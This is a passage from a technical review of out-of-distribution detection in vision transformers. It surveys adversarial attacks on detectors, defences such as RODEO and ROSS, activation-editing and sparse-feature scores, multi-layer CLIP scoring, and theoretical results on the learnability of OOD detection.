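In every test except relative Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, the altered OOD images usually scored as more familiar than real CIFAR-100 photographs. In one example, an aeroplane image's squared Mahalanobis distance fell from about 2,800 to about 600, well below that of a typical ID image. The attack also worked in the opposite direction, raising the distance of a CIFAR-100 crab image from about 1,000 to about 2,800. However, the AUROC figures cover only altered OOD images.

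The CLIP detector did worst even though it was given the most information. It compares each image with the names of both the ID and the OOD classes, which are supplied in advance.

Mahalanobis distance detects unaltered SVHN house numbers more easily than unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC was lower on SVHN after the images were altered. Fort treats this as weak evidence that far-OOD images are more vulnerable to attack. At the least, a high AUROC on ordinary images doesn't indicate how well a detector will resist deliberate changes.

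### Do distances or ensembles hold up better?

On CIFAR-10, relative Mahalanobis distance kept an AUROC about 30 points higher than the plain version and 44 points higher than softmax confidence. One likely reason is that changes in directions that don't separate the classes cancel out of the relative score, leaving the attacker fewer useful directions. But on SVHN, the relative version led the plain one by only about 9 points, and both fell below chance.

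The lead also depended on the size of the image being altered. When Fort allowed changes only to the original 32 × 32-pixel images, before enlargement, plain Mahalanobis distance kept an AUROC of 93.11% and the relative version 90.13%, which reverses their order. The enlarged image has 144 times as many values to alter. This test used only 32 images, and photographs taken at full resolution would get little of this protection, because the attacker controls every pixel the model receives.

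Averaging the scores of two models also helped. Fort combined a ViT-L/16 with a hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a ViT-L/32, both taking 224 × 224-pixel images, and attacked the average directly. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC after the attack was 56.14% and 54.94% for the separate models and 68.67% for the pair. With relative Mahalanobis distance, the pair's AUROC fell from 97.69% on unaltered images to 78.64% after the attack. The paper lists this drop as 9.05 points, but the difference is 19.05.

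The evidence that these changes damage the scores is stronger than the evidence for how the scores rank. Fort used one short search with a setting he calls arbitrary, and a more thorough search might lower some scores more than others. A shift of 1/255 is also only an eighth of the limit commonly used elsewhere.

Mirzaei and colleagues ran a much tougher test, altering both ID and OOD images by up to 8/255. On a ViT, the average AUROC of softmax confidence over several OOD sets fell from 99.5% to 0.0% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, and from 95.1% to 0.0% with CIFAR-100. At the reported precision, this means every altered OOD image scored as more familiar than every altered ID image. They don't report comparable figures for Mahalanobis distance on that ViT, so we can't tell from this test how far the relative version's advantage extends.

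### Why Mahalanobis distance can look robust

Mahalanobis distance performed best when Lorenz and colleagues tested how well 16 post-hoc detectors separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from versions altered to fool a ResNet-50 classifier. Against PGD, a standard white-box attack, the AUROC was 99.95% for Mahalanobis distance, 95.23% for relative Mahalanobis distance, 55.74% for nearest neighbours and 4.08% for softmax confidence. Softmax confidence scored so low because the attack tends to make the classifier very confident in a wrong label.

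These results are compatible with Fort's, whose attack targeted Mahalanobis distance itself. The attack here targeted only the classifier and left unusual embeddings, which Mahalanobis distance detected. The near-perfect figure also doesn't carry over to every attack on the classifier. Against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 49.18%, below the 60.76% of softmax confidence.

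The study also lists results for a transformer, Swin-T, but every digit matches the results for a ResNet-18 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the results are not reliable evidence about transformers.

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. Designers should first test a detector against strong attacks at full strength, then on larger models and datasets than a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They should next add a countermeasure, and finally test the detector against adaptive attacks, which take the detector and its defences into account. Lorenz and colleagues did not reach the last level in their own experiments. They don't regard passing it as the ultimate goal of OOD detection, but it is the most important level for a detector that has to withstand a deliberate attacker.

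### What defences cost

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images as well as ordinary ones. A detector also needs to train on altered outliers, but nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar image in advance. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALOE, which uses an auxiliary set of outliers, and reported an AUROC improvement of 58.4% on CIFAR-10. RODEO, the method of Mirzaei and colleagues, instead generates outliers that resemble the known classes. For the class "screw", these might show nails or broken screws.

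The table gives average AUROC in the tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, before and after an attack of up to 8/255. PLP is a CLIP-based detector without adversarial training, and ATD is another adversarially trained detector.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, softmax | 99.5% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PLP | 98.4% | 0.1% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
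| ALOE | 97.8% | 5.0% | 79.3% | 24.9% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 69.1% | 87.7% | 54.8% |
| RODEO | 93.2% | 69.5% | 88.1% | 64.7% |

ALOE's drop to 5.0% shows how much a defence's reported strength depends on the test. Mirzaei and colleagues say some methods score lower than in their original papers because the new test allows larger changes and alters every test image.

On unaltered images, RODEO trails the undefended ViT by 6 to 7 points. The gap looks larger when the known and unknown classes come from the same dataset. With 60% of CIFAR-10 treated as known, RODEO had an AUROC of 79.6% before the attack, compared with 96.8% for the ViT. Differences in pretraining may explain part of these gaps, but Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and report that RODEO does better on unaltered images without adversarial training.

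ROSS, a detector by Stoica and colleagues, requires no retraining. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, takes the median of their scores and gives a bonus to images whose scores are both high and stable. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best version of ROSS had an AUROC of about 59%, both when the attack lowered the scores of ID images and when it raised those of OOD images. Plain softmax confidence had 28% and 4%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, however, every version of ROSS had an AUROC below 45%, which is worse than chance.

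Adding more noise makes ROSS more resistant to attack but worse at detection on ordinary images. With little noise, its AUROC was 91.15% on ordinary CIFAR-10 tests and 18.94% when the attack raised OOD scores. With ten times as much noise, the figures were 58.84% and 50.46%. A detector that ignored the image would also get 50%, so most of the apparent robustness comes from a score that no longer depends much on what the image shows.

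ROSS also assumes that the scores of OOD images vary more under noise than those of in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10, stability alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 70.45%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the AUROC was only 34.35% and 38.44%, so the OOD images there were usually more stable. Most of the attacks in the study target the underlying score rather than ROSS itself. An adaptive test did less damage, but it used only five noisy copies and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

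### Has any transformer detector kept its performance?

None of these tests shows a transformer detector staying close to its ordinary AUROC under a strong white-box attack on its own score. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) likewise says that existing methods still struggle under attack.

The closest thing to a partial success comes from a related task, finding defects in manufactured objects. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses nearest-neighbour distances between DINOv2 embeddings and a defence that includes random pixel shifts. At 8/255, the image-level AUROC was 76.2% with the small transformer, 68.0% with the base model and 69.8% with the large one. The paper suggests that larger networks amplify small changes as the changes pass through more layers.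 If that also holds for OOD detection, the bigger backbones that help on ordinary images could be easier to attack.

More robust embeddings might help distance-based detectors. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP and DINO transformers to resist small changes, which made their embeddings match human judgements of image similarity more closely. Such training usually reduces performance, so this result is an exception, but judging whether two pictures look alike is easier than separating familiar classes from similar unfamiliar ones.

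Robustness to small pixel changes may also not extend to other kinds of change. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) found that detectors trained against per-pixel changes were still vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or rescaling the image.

Another approach is to check images for tampering before trusting the OOD score. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) builds on the finding that changes too small for people to see still shift CLIP's embeddings, and that the shift grows with the size of the permitted change. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses models that link images and text to find altered images. Such a check could catch images made to fool only the classifier or the OOD detector. But an attacker who knows about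 the check can try to fool it at the same time, so it needs testing against adaptive attacks as much as the detector does.

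## Do other signals inside the transformer work better?

The simplest way to improve on softmax confidence or embedding distance is to use both. The OODformer rule of Koner and colleagues flags an image that fails either cut-off, so it never accepts more OOD images than either test does alone, but it raises more false alarms.

Suppose each test flags 5% of ID images. If the two tests flag exactly the same images, the combined rate is still 5%, and if they never flag the same image, it is 10%. If their errors are independent, it is

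$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%.$$

Both scores come from the same embedding, so their errors probably overlap, which would put the rate somewhere below 9.75%.

The value of the second test depends on what it catches that the first one misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, Mahalanobis distance on the augreg ViT caught 69 and raised 495 false alarms. Adding a softmax test with independent errors would bring the false alarms to about 965. Even if softmax caught all 31 remaining OOD images, it would add about 15 false alarms for each one, and the share of correct alarms would fall from 12% to 9%.

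An operator might accept about 965 false alarms if missing an OOD image could do serious harm. But the distance test alone would produce about as many if its cut-off were tightened to flag 9.75% of ID images. The softmax test is worth adding only if the two tests together catch more OOD images than the tighter distance test would.

Combining softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance might work better than using either alone. On a pretrained ViT-B/16, softmax accepted nearly all of NINCO's Windsor chairs and Mahalanobis distance accepted most of its high heels, but each did better on the other's weak class. Flagging any image that fails either test would let through at most 15.5% of the chairs and 46.5% of the heels. However, Koner and colleagues report AUROCs for each signal separately, which don't show whether the combination beats a stricter cut-off on distance alone.

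ViM avoids the second cut-off by combining part of the embedding with the logits in one score, but a weak component can make the combined score worse. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) compared many detectors on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. The energy score, one of ViM's two components, had an average FPR95 of 88.49% over five OOD sets. ViM had 47.02%, slightly worse than the 44.43% for Mahalanobis distance alone.

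### Keeping the order of the activations and replacing their values

Several detectors edit the embedding before the head turns it into logits. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose an edit that keeps only the order of the activations (the numbers in the embedding).

The method first sorts the 768 activations of each training image from largest to smallest, then averages the sorted lists position by position. The result is a reference profile $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{768}$. For a new image, let $\pi(j)$ be the place in the embedding that holds the $j$-th largest activation. The method overwrites that activation with the $j$-th reference value:

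$$\bar{h}_{\pi(j)} = \mu_j.$$

For example, a reference profile of (3, 1, −2) changes the embedding (5, −1, 2) to (3, −2, 1). The head then computes logits from the edited embedding, and the detector computes their energy score.

After the edit, every embedding contains the same 768 values in a different order. All embeddings therefore have the same norm, as in Mahalanobis++, but here they also have the same distribution of values. Two images can then differ only in which activations rank high and which rank low.

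On a ViT-B/16, the edit cut the energy score's average FPR95 from 88.48% to 55.19% and raised its AUROC from 72.35% to 81.48%. Classification accuracy stayed at 81.14%. Guglielmo and Masana did not tune anything on OOD images, whereas the other editing methods in their main comparison had settings chosen on OOD data.

Most of those competing methods did badly on the ViT. One of them, SCALE, multiplies the embedding by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. In an ordinary ResNet, the ReLU outputs are never negative, so $r$ is at least 1. A ViT's embedding also has negative entries, so the sum of all the activations can be close to zero or below it. For (5, 3, −6, −4), using the two largest activations, $r = -2/8 = -0.25$, so SCALE shrinks an embedding it was meant to enlarge. This faulty scaling can't be the only problem, because ASH-P, which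 sets the smaller activations to zero without rescaling, had an AUROC of 22.32% on the same model, far below chance.

The edit helps mainly by making the scores less spread out. Guglielmo and Masana show this on a ResNet-50 rather than a transformer. Before the edit, the energy score averaged 17.16 for ImageNet images and 12.31 for OOD images, with standard deviations of 4.38 and 2.48. After it, the averages were slightly closer together, at 16.94 and 12.55, but the standard deviations fell to 3.12 and 1.87, so the two groups overlapped less.

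The method still relies on unfamiliar images scoring lower. It gives them the activation values of an average training image, which makes them more familiar in that respect, so the head has to score them lower based on the unfamiliar order of their activations.

Guglielmo and Masana also combined the ranked edit with Mahalanobis distance. On a Swin transformer, the average FPR95 was 52.4% for the plain distance, 38.9% after scaling every embedding to the same length, and 37.6% after the ranked edit. For relative Mahalanobis distance, the figures were 48.7%, 39.3% and 38.8%. Length normalisation alone therefore gave nearly all of the improvement.

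### Breaking the embedding into sparse features

Each number in an embedding can respond to several unrelated things, such as fur, wheels and a blue background. Oh and colleagues try to separate these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Researchers had previously used sparse autoencoders mostly to interpret language models.

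The autoencoder turns the 768 numbers of the ViT's class token into 7,680 features, keeps the 128 most active, sets the rest to zero, and learns to rebuild the original vector from those 128. Training it on embeddings of the ImageNet training set took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card and left the ViT unchanged.

A class's profile is the average of the features over its training images. Related classes have similar profiles (the cosine similarity between Eskimo dog and Siberian husky is 0.939), while most other pairs of classes have profiles with almost nothing in common.

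To score an image, the detector looks up the profile of the class the ViT predicted and keeps the 15% of features that are most active in it. It divides the image's activations on these features by their sum, which gives proportions $P_i$, and does the same for the profile, which gives $Q_i$. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$D(x) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

A large value means that the image divides its activation among the class's features in an unusual way.

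Suppose a class has three main features with average activations of 6, 3 and 1. An image with activations of 2, 2 and 2 gets a divergence of 0.24. An image with activations of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 gets zero because each activation is half the class average, so the proportions are the same.

The second case matters because Oh and colleagues found that OOD images activate the main features of the class the ViT assigns them to and barely activate those of unrelated classes, which explains why the ViT chooses that class. These activations are weaker and more evenly spread than those of real members of the class. The divergence uses only the difference in spread, because dividing by the sum removes the difference in strength.

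These findings support a weaker form of the usual assumption. An unfamiliar image resembles its predicted class, but usually less closely than a real member does. The detector still measures similarity to a class average, though in different coordinates, and it would accept an unfamiliar object whose features happened to be in the right proportions.

Both papers seem to use the same ViT-B/16, since the accuracy and baseline scores they report for it match almost exactly. Their detectors can therefore be compared. The figures are averages over SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

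| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 88.49% | 72.35% |
| Softmax confidence | 63.75% | 81.03% |
| Energy score after the ranked edit | 55.19% | 81.48% |
| ViM | 47.02% | 86.51% |
| Mahalanobis | 44.43% | 87.18% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.40% | 87.60% |
| Sparse features | 40.96% | 87.26% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, embeddings scaled to length one | 40.34% | 88.47% |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings scaled to length one | 39.48% | 88.69% |

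The ranked edit improves the energy score, but the edited score's AUROC is still barely above that of softmax confidence, and its FPR95 is almost 11 points worse than that of plain Mahalanobis distance. The sparse features have an FPR95 22.8 points lower than softmax confidence and 3.5 points lower than plain Mahalanobis distance. About half of the gain over Mahalanobis comes from Textures, where the FPR95 fell from 38.90% to 30.44%. On NINCO, which has more carefully checked images, it fell only from 48.76% to 48.06%.

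Oh and colleagues describe the average FPR95 of their sparse features as the best among the methods in their main comparison, which leaves out the two length-normalised scores. They report those scores in a supplement, separately for each OOD set, and if we average the figures, both scores do better than the sparse features. Dividing an embedding by its length takes one line of code, so the autoencoder's extra complexity isn't justified for detection on this model. Its features may still help explain why the ViT assigned an unfamiliar image to a particular class, although Oh and colleagues did not examine what individual features represent.

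Even the 40.96% is probably somewhat optimistic. Oh and colleagues compared twelve combinations of feature count and sparsity on the OOD test sets and kept the one with the lowest average FPR95. They also used performance sweeps to choose the 15%, within a range suggested by how many features each class activates. They report that results change little across reasonable settings, which limits the bias, but even a small bias could matter when the leads are only a few points.

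Sparse features alone did not improve detection, and the gain came from comparing proportions. Euclidean distance between the sparse activations and the class profile had an FPR95 of 44.83%, about the same as Mahalanobis distance on the original embedding. Cosine distance was worse, at 57.45%.

The ranking also changes with the model and dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, sparse features had an average FPR95 of 45.39%, against 58.17% for softmax confidence, 46.99% for Mahalanobis distance and 40.22% for ViM. On a Swin transformer, the five individual results for sparse features average 43.59%, compared with 57.87% for softmax, 45.50% for Mahalanobis and 43.91% for relative Mahalanobis. The paper's main Swin table lists different averages, in which both Mahalanobis scores beat sparse features, but these averages do not match the individual results.

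### Changing what the model learns or receives

Other work changes the transformer itself. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection: Masked Image Modeling is All You Need* (2023) changed the pretraining task so that the model learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. The hope is that a model that has to reconstruct whole images will learn more about what its training data looks like than one that only has to classify them.

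The detector in that work still uses distance, so it makes the usual assumption that OOD images lie far from the centre of the ID data in feature space. Masked-image pretraining is meant to make that assumption hold more often, but when an unfamiliar image lands close to a known class, the detector is as likely as before to miss it.

*PViT* (2024), short for "prior-augmented vision transformer", changes the input instead, giving the transformer an extra token that carries the prediction of a previously trained model. The extra prediction could help detect an unfamiliar image if the two models respond to it differently, but not if both confidently classify a mountain as a truck.

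### Comparing an image with class names

CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, can detect OOD images without any ID training photographs. An operator writes a short text for each known class, such as "a photo of a truck", and CLIP turns each text into a vector $T_c$ in the same space as its image embeddings. The standard score, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies a softmax to the cosine similarities between the image's vector $I$ and all the class vectors:

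$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{\cos(I,\,T_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(I,\,T_j)/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, not a cut-off. The score is softmax confidence computed from similarities instead of logits, so it depends on the similarities only through their differences.

MCM compares images with class names instead of class means, but it still assumes that an unfamiliar image will match them less distinctly. That assumption fails most often on near-OOD images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) reports AUROCs for MCM of 73.53% on NINCO and 62.71% on SSB-hard. The supervised ViT-B/16 in the table above got 78.11% and 68.94% on the same datasets with ordinary softmax confidence.

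A CLIP detector can partly avoid the assumption because text labels are easy to add. NegLabel, one of the methods that Meza De la Jara and colleagues build on, also compares the image with labels for things outside the known classes. It can then detect an unfamiliar image that matches "truck" well, as long as the image matches one of the extra labels, perhaps "mountain", better. With ImageNet as the ID set, the average FPR95 over iNaturalist, Textures, Places and SUN (another collection of scene photographs) was 42.27% for MCM, 25.40% for NegLabel and 17.51% for CSP, a related method.

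These gains are large, but they depend on the extra labels covering the out-of-distribution images, and all four test sets show plants, scenes or patterns that are easy to describe in words. A butterfly species that looks almost exactly like a known one would be a harder test. Extra labels also don't protect against an attacker, as Fort's attack on a CLIP detector showed.

### Adding scores from earlier layers

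The methods so far use the network's last layer. Meza De la Jara and colleagues test whether earlier layers contain useful information for out-of-distribution detection, on CLIP and several other models, without retraining.

For CLIP, they take the image's representation at each layer, pass it through the same normalisation and projection that the last layer uses, and compute an MCM score. A single earlier layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers, always including the last, worked much better. If $C$ is the chosen set of layers, the score is

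$$s_C(x) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{\ell \in C} s^{(\ell)}_{\text{MCM}}(x).$$

They choose the set using unlabelled ID images only. For each candidate set of up to five layers, they compute the averaged scores, sort them into a histogram and measure its entropy,

$$H(C) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. The entropy is zero if all the images fall into one bin and $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ if they divide evenly among four. The method picks the set with the lowest entropy, which takes about 50 seconds on one graphics card.

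Low entropy means that familiar images get similar scores, but unfamiliar images may get those scores too. A score that was the same for every image would have zero entropy and be useless for detection. For CLIP, the rule seems to work in practice, because sets with lower entropy tended to have a lower FPR95 across four OOD datasets.

The table gives the FPR95 of CLIP with ImageNet as the ID set.

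| OOD set | MCM, last layer | MCM, several layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67% | 15.98% |
| Textures | 57.34% | 25.51% |
| Places | 43.67% | 35.71% |
| SUN | 37.41% | 45.58% |
| NINCO | 79.69% | 66.74% |
| SSB-hard | 90.47% | 82.80% |

The average over the first four sets fell from 42.27% to 30.70%, even though the result on SUN got worse by 8 points. Meza De la Jara and colleagues write that scene photographs benefit most because early layers retain layout and background. In this table, however, the scenes benefit least. The explanation may hold for some of their other set-ups, but it can't account for these results.

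The gain also depends heavily on the model. A CLIP model with larger patches, ViT-B/32, improved even more, from 45.61% to 29.01%, while the larger ViT-L/14 barely changed, from 37.16% to 37.09%. Supervised ViTs, which were used for most results on embedding distance, also hardly changed.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute this to differences between the layers. CLIP's layers hold fairly distinct information but often predict the same class, so each can add evidence. In a supervised ViT, the earlier layers give nearly equal probabilities to all the classes, and confidence rises abruptly near the end. Averaging in a layer that gives almost every image the same score shifts all the totals by about the same amount, so their order, and therefore the AUROC, barely changes.

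Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the layers without OOD images, but they used OOD test sets to examine the effects of the maximum number of layers, the number of bins and the temperature. Results were stable for three to six layers, 16 to 128 bins and temperatures from 0.25 to 2. The best layers differ between ID datasets, so an operator has to repeat the selection for each new set of known classes. Only four sets of layers were among the 50 best for both ImageNet and Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs.

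Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) also use several layers in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, aiming to detect adversarial attacks and misclassified ID images as well as OOD inputs.

The CLIP method still assumes that each layer's score is lower for unfamiliar images, at least on average, and using more layers doesn't remove that assumption. The main comparisons also leave out Mahalanobis distance. On NINCO and SSB-hard together, the multi-layer score had an FPR95 of 74.77% and an AUROC of 75.71%, while plain Mahalanobis distance on the supervised ViT-B/16 in Oh and colleagues' tests had an FPR95 of 66.11% and an AUROC of 79.04%. The two models were trained very differently, and the CLIP method needs only class names, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs labelled photographs. For an operator who has those photographs, though, Mahalanobis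 distance is still the better of the two on near-OOD images.

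## Why is there no detector that works for every transformer?

A universal detector could mean a score that beats all the others on every trained model, a theory that guarantees detection for every pair of known and unknown classes, or a single detector that catches every kind of unfamiliar image. Each faces a different obstacle.

### Does one score win on every model?

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared 20 scores on two networks: VGG-13, an older convolutional design trained from scratch, and a ViT fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The known classes came from Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and a version of CIFAR-100 that merges its classes into 20 larger ones. The paper grouped the OOD sets as near, middle or far by their distance from the known images in CLIP's embeddings. It ran each set-up five times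 with different random seeds and used a statistical test to identify the scores that effectively tied for first.

| OOD images | Usual winners on VGG-13 | Usual winners on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No single family |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, ViM, the residual used in ViM |

CTM compares an embedding's direction with the class averages, fDBD uses its distance from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide uses nearby training embeddings. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how poorly a curved surface fitted to the training embeddings reproduces a new embedding. pNML uses the classifier's output. For both middle and far images, no detector that usually wins on VGG-13 also usually wins on the ViT.

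The two networks differ in pretraining as well as architecture, so the table can't show that the transformer design is what changes the winners. Krumpl and colleagues avoid this problem because their 56 models are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD image | 34% |
| Pairing of model and detector | 21% |
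| Model alone | 10% |
| Detector alone | 7% |
| Other combinations and unexplained variation | 28% |

The choice of detector alone explains little of the variation in detection performance. The pairing of detector and model explains three times as much, and excluding the near-OOD sets, which are hard for every detector, raises that share to about a third.

ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large activations, can do much worse when the model is trained differently. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, its FPR95 was 16.75% on the standard ResNet-50, 40.46% after training with mixup, and 58.51% after training with CutMix. It was 88.55% on a model trained with a modern recipe that includes both, even though that model was more accurate on ImageNet than the standard one (80.9% compared with 76.2%).

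SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but that average was still 5.15, where 1 is best. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses feature statistics from many layers, came second with 6.54 and varied less from model to model.

In their supplement, Krumpl and colleagues repeat the test on four ViT-B/16 models trained in different ways on ImageNet-1k alone. Detectors that reshape activations, such as SCALE and ReAct, got much worse. Nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM held up comparatively well. Four models are too few to establish a ranking for transformers, and Krumpl and colleagues call the test preliminary. Its results agree with the earlier comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, in which the best detector also changed from one classifier to the next.

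### Which properties of a model predict its best score?

Krumpl and colleagues' earlier results showed that classification accuracy is a poor guide. Calibration is not much better. Across all their ResNet-50s, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was −0.17, mostly because of the adversarially trained models. Among models that differed in data augmentation, the correlation was not significant.

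The systematic analysis had more success with the geometry of the embeddings. It uses measures of neural collapse, a pattern that appears in classifiers after long training. The embeddings of each class contract towards their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and the head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean. One of the eight measures compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

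$$\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of embeddings around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means themselves, and $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse. For two one-dimensional classes with means −1 and +1, the measure is 0.005 if the variance within each class is 0.01, and 0.5 if it is 1. Lower values mean more collapse.

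Scores based on class averages or class boundaries did better on more collapsed models, while scores based on gradients or reconstruction did better on less collapsed ones. Class averages probably work better on collapsed models because an average describes a tight cluster more accurately than a scattered class. Models with similar geometry also tended to have similar detector rankings (correlation of 0.59 for the ViT and 0.31 to 0.68 for the three ways of training VGG-13).

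The analysis then used these measures to choose detectors without any OOD images. It fitted a predictor to the VGG-13 results and used it to shortlist about four to six scores for a ResNet-18. On the paper's error scale, the gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all the scores was 1.02 for near-OOD images and 0.39 for far-OOD images, compared with 2.07 and 2.40 for CTM, the strongest single choice.

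That comparison overstates how well the predictor works, because it sets the best score on the shortlist against one fixed score, and an operator without OOD images couldn't tell which score on the shortlist was best. The test also goes only from one convolutional network to another, so whether the predictor would work for a transformer is unknown. According to the paper, it could fail when a model has a different kind of geometry.

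Preprocessing that helps one model can fail on another. Filtering embeddings through the main directions of the whole training set improved many detection scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network. On the ViT, the largest gain came from using only the main directions of the predicted class. That second filter made detection with CTM significantly worse on VGG-13. The paper's explanation is that a fine-tuned ViT keeps features from pretraining that have little to do with the known classes, and that a filter for each class removes them better.

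### When known and unknown images overlap

Perhaps a sufficiently good algorithm could adapt to any model and any data. The main theoretical argument against this comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They define the risk of a detector $h$ as

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is its average loss on ID images, $R_{\text{out}}$ is its average loss on OOD images, and $\alpha$ is the share of OOD images in use. The training algorithm sees only ID images and doesn't know $\alpha$. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm gets as close as we like to the lowest risk that any detector of its type can reach. It must do so for every $\alpha$ and every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, at a rate that holds for all of them.

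Their central result is that no algorithm can learn to separate ID from OOD across all distributions if some of the pairs overlap, meaning that the same image could come from either distribution. The only exceptions are trivial types of detector that have no real decision to make.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that some photographs are so blurred that a truck, which is a known class, and a pickup truck, which is not, produce exactly the same picture. If a fraction $\alpha$ of these photographs are OOD, a detector that accepts the picture has a risk of $\alpha$, and one that rejects it has a risk of $1-\alpha$. Accepting is better if 10% are OOD (0.1 against 0.9), and rejecting is better if 90% are. The training images contain no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm has to use one rule for every $\alpha$, and that rule will be far from the best for some values. This shortfall is in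 addition to the unavoidable errors on ambiguous images, because the definition compares the algorithm with the best possible detector, which makes those errors too.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory to the usual evaluation measures and gives impossibility results for those as well, including AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

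### Why removing the overlap is not enough

Detection can be unlearnable even if no image could come from both distributions. A finite training set leaves gaps between its images, and a gap could hold either new photographs of known classes or unknown objects. Fang and colleagues proved that, for ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the input space is finite. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm" and that different situations need different algorithms. They are more hopeful about far-OOD images, whose classes and style both differ clearly from the training data.

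Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether the definition was too strict, since it requires one number of training images, fixed in advance, to be enough for every distribution. They also considered a looser version in which the algorithm can keep drawing more training images, with no limit set beforehand. The table shows their results for the case where ID and OOD images don't overlap.

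| Further assumption | Learnable in the looser sense? | Learnable with a fixed number of images? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between ID and OOD images | Yes | Yes, if the ID images lie in a region of limited size |
| A smooth density for the ID or the OOD images | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| A convex ID region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| A convex ID region and a density for the ID images | Yes | No |

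The result that assumes a minimum distance between ID and OOD images is the most relevant to embeddings. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if no OOD distribution consistent with the training images could have produced it. If every OOD image is more than $\tau$ away from every possible ID image, the algorithm accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training image. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$ and a cut-off of $\tau$, so the theory gives some support to a method already in use.

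But the number of training images needed can be impractically large. In 768 dimensions, a ball of radius $2\tau$ can hold at least $2^{768}$ points, or about $10^{231}$, that are all more than $\tau$ apart. If the ID images were spread evenly over those points, the detector would need training images at most of the points before it accepted most new ID images. Real embeddings are much less spread out. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the worst case lacks.

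Nobody can check in advance that a trained transformer leaves a gap between its known classes and other inputs. Classifiers have mistaken viceroy butterflies for monarchs, which shows that the gap can be very narrow, if it exists at all.

### A theorem for transformers

Zhou and colleagues extended this theory to transformers. Their theorem includes a condition on the training loss. Write $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$ for the cost of answering $\hat{y}$ when the correct class is $y$, and let class $K+1$ mean "OOD". For any two known classes $y_1$ and $y_2$, the condition is

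$$\ell(y_2, y_1) \le \ell(K+1, y_1).$$

Under two conditions, OOD detection with a transformer is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. ID and OOD images must not overlap, and the loss for rejecting a known truck as OOD must be at least as large as the loss for calling it a frog.

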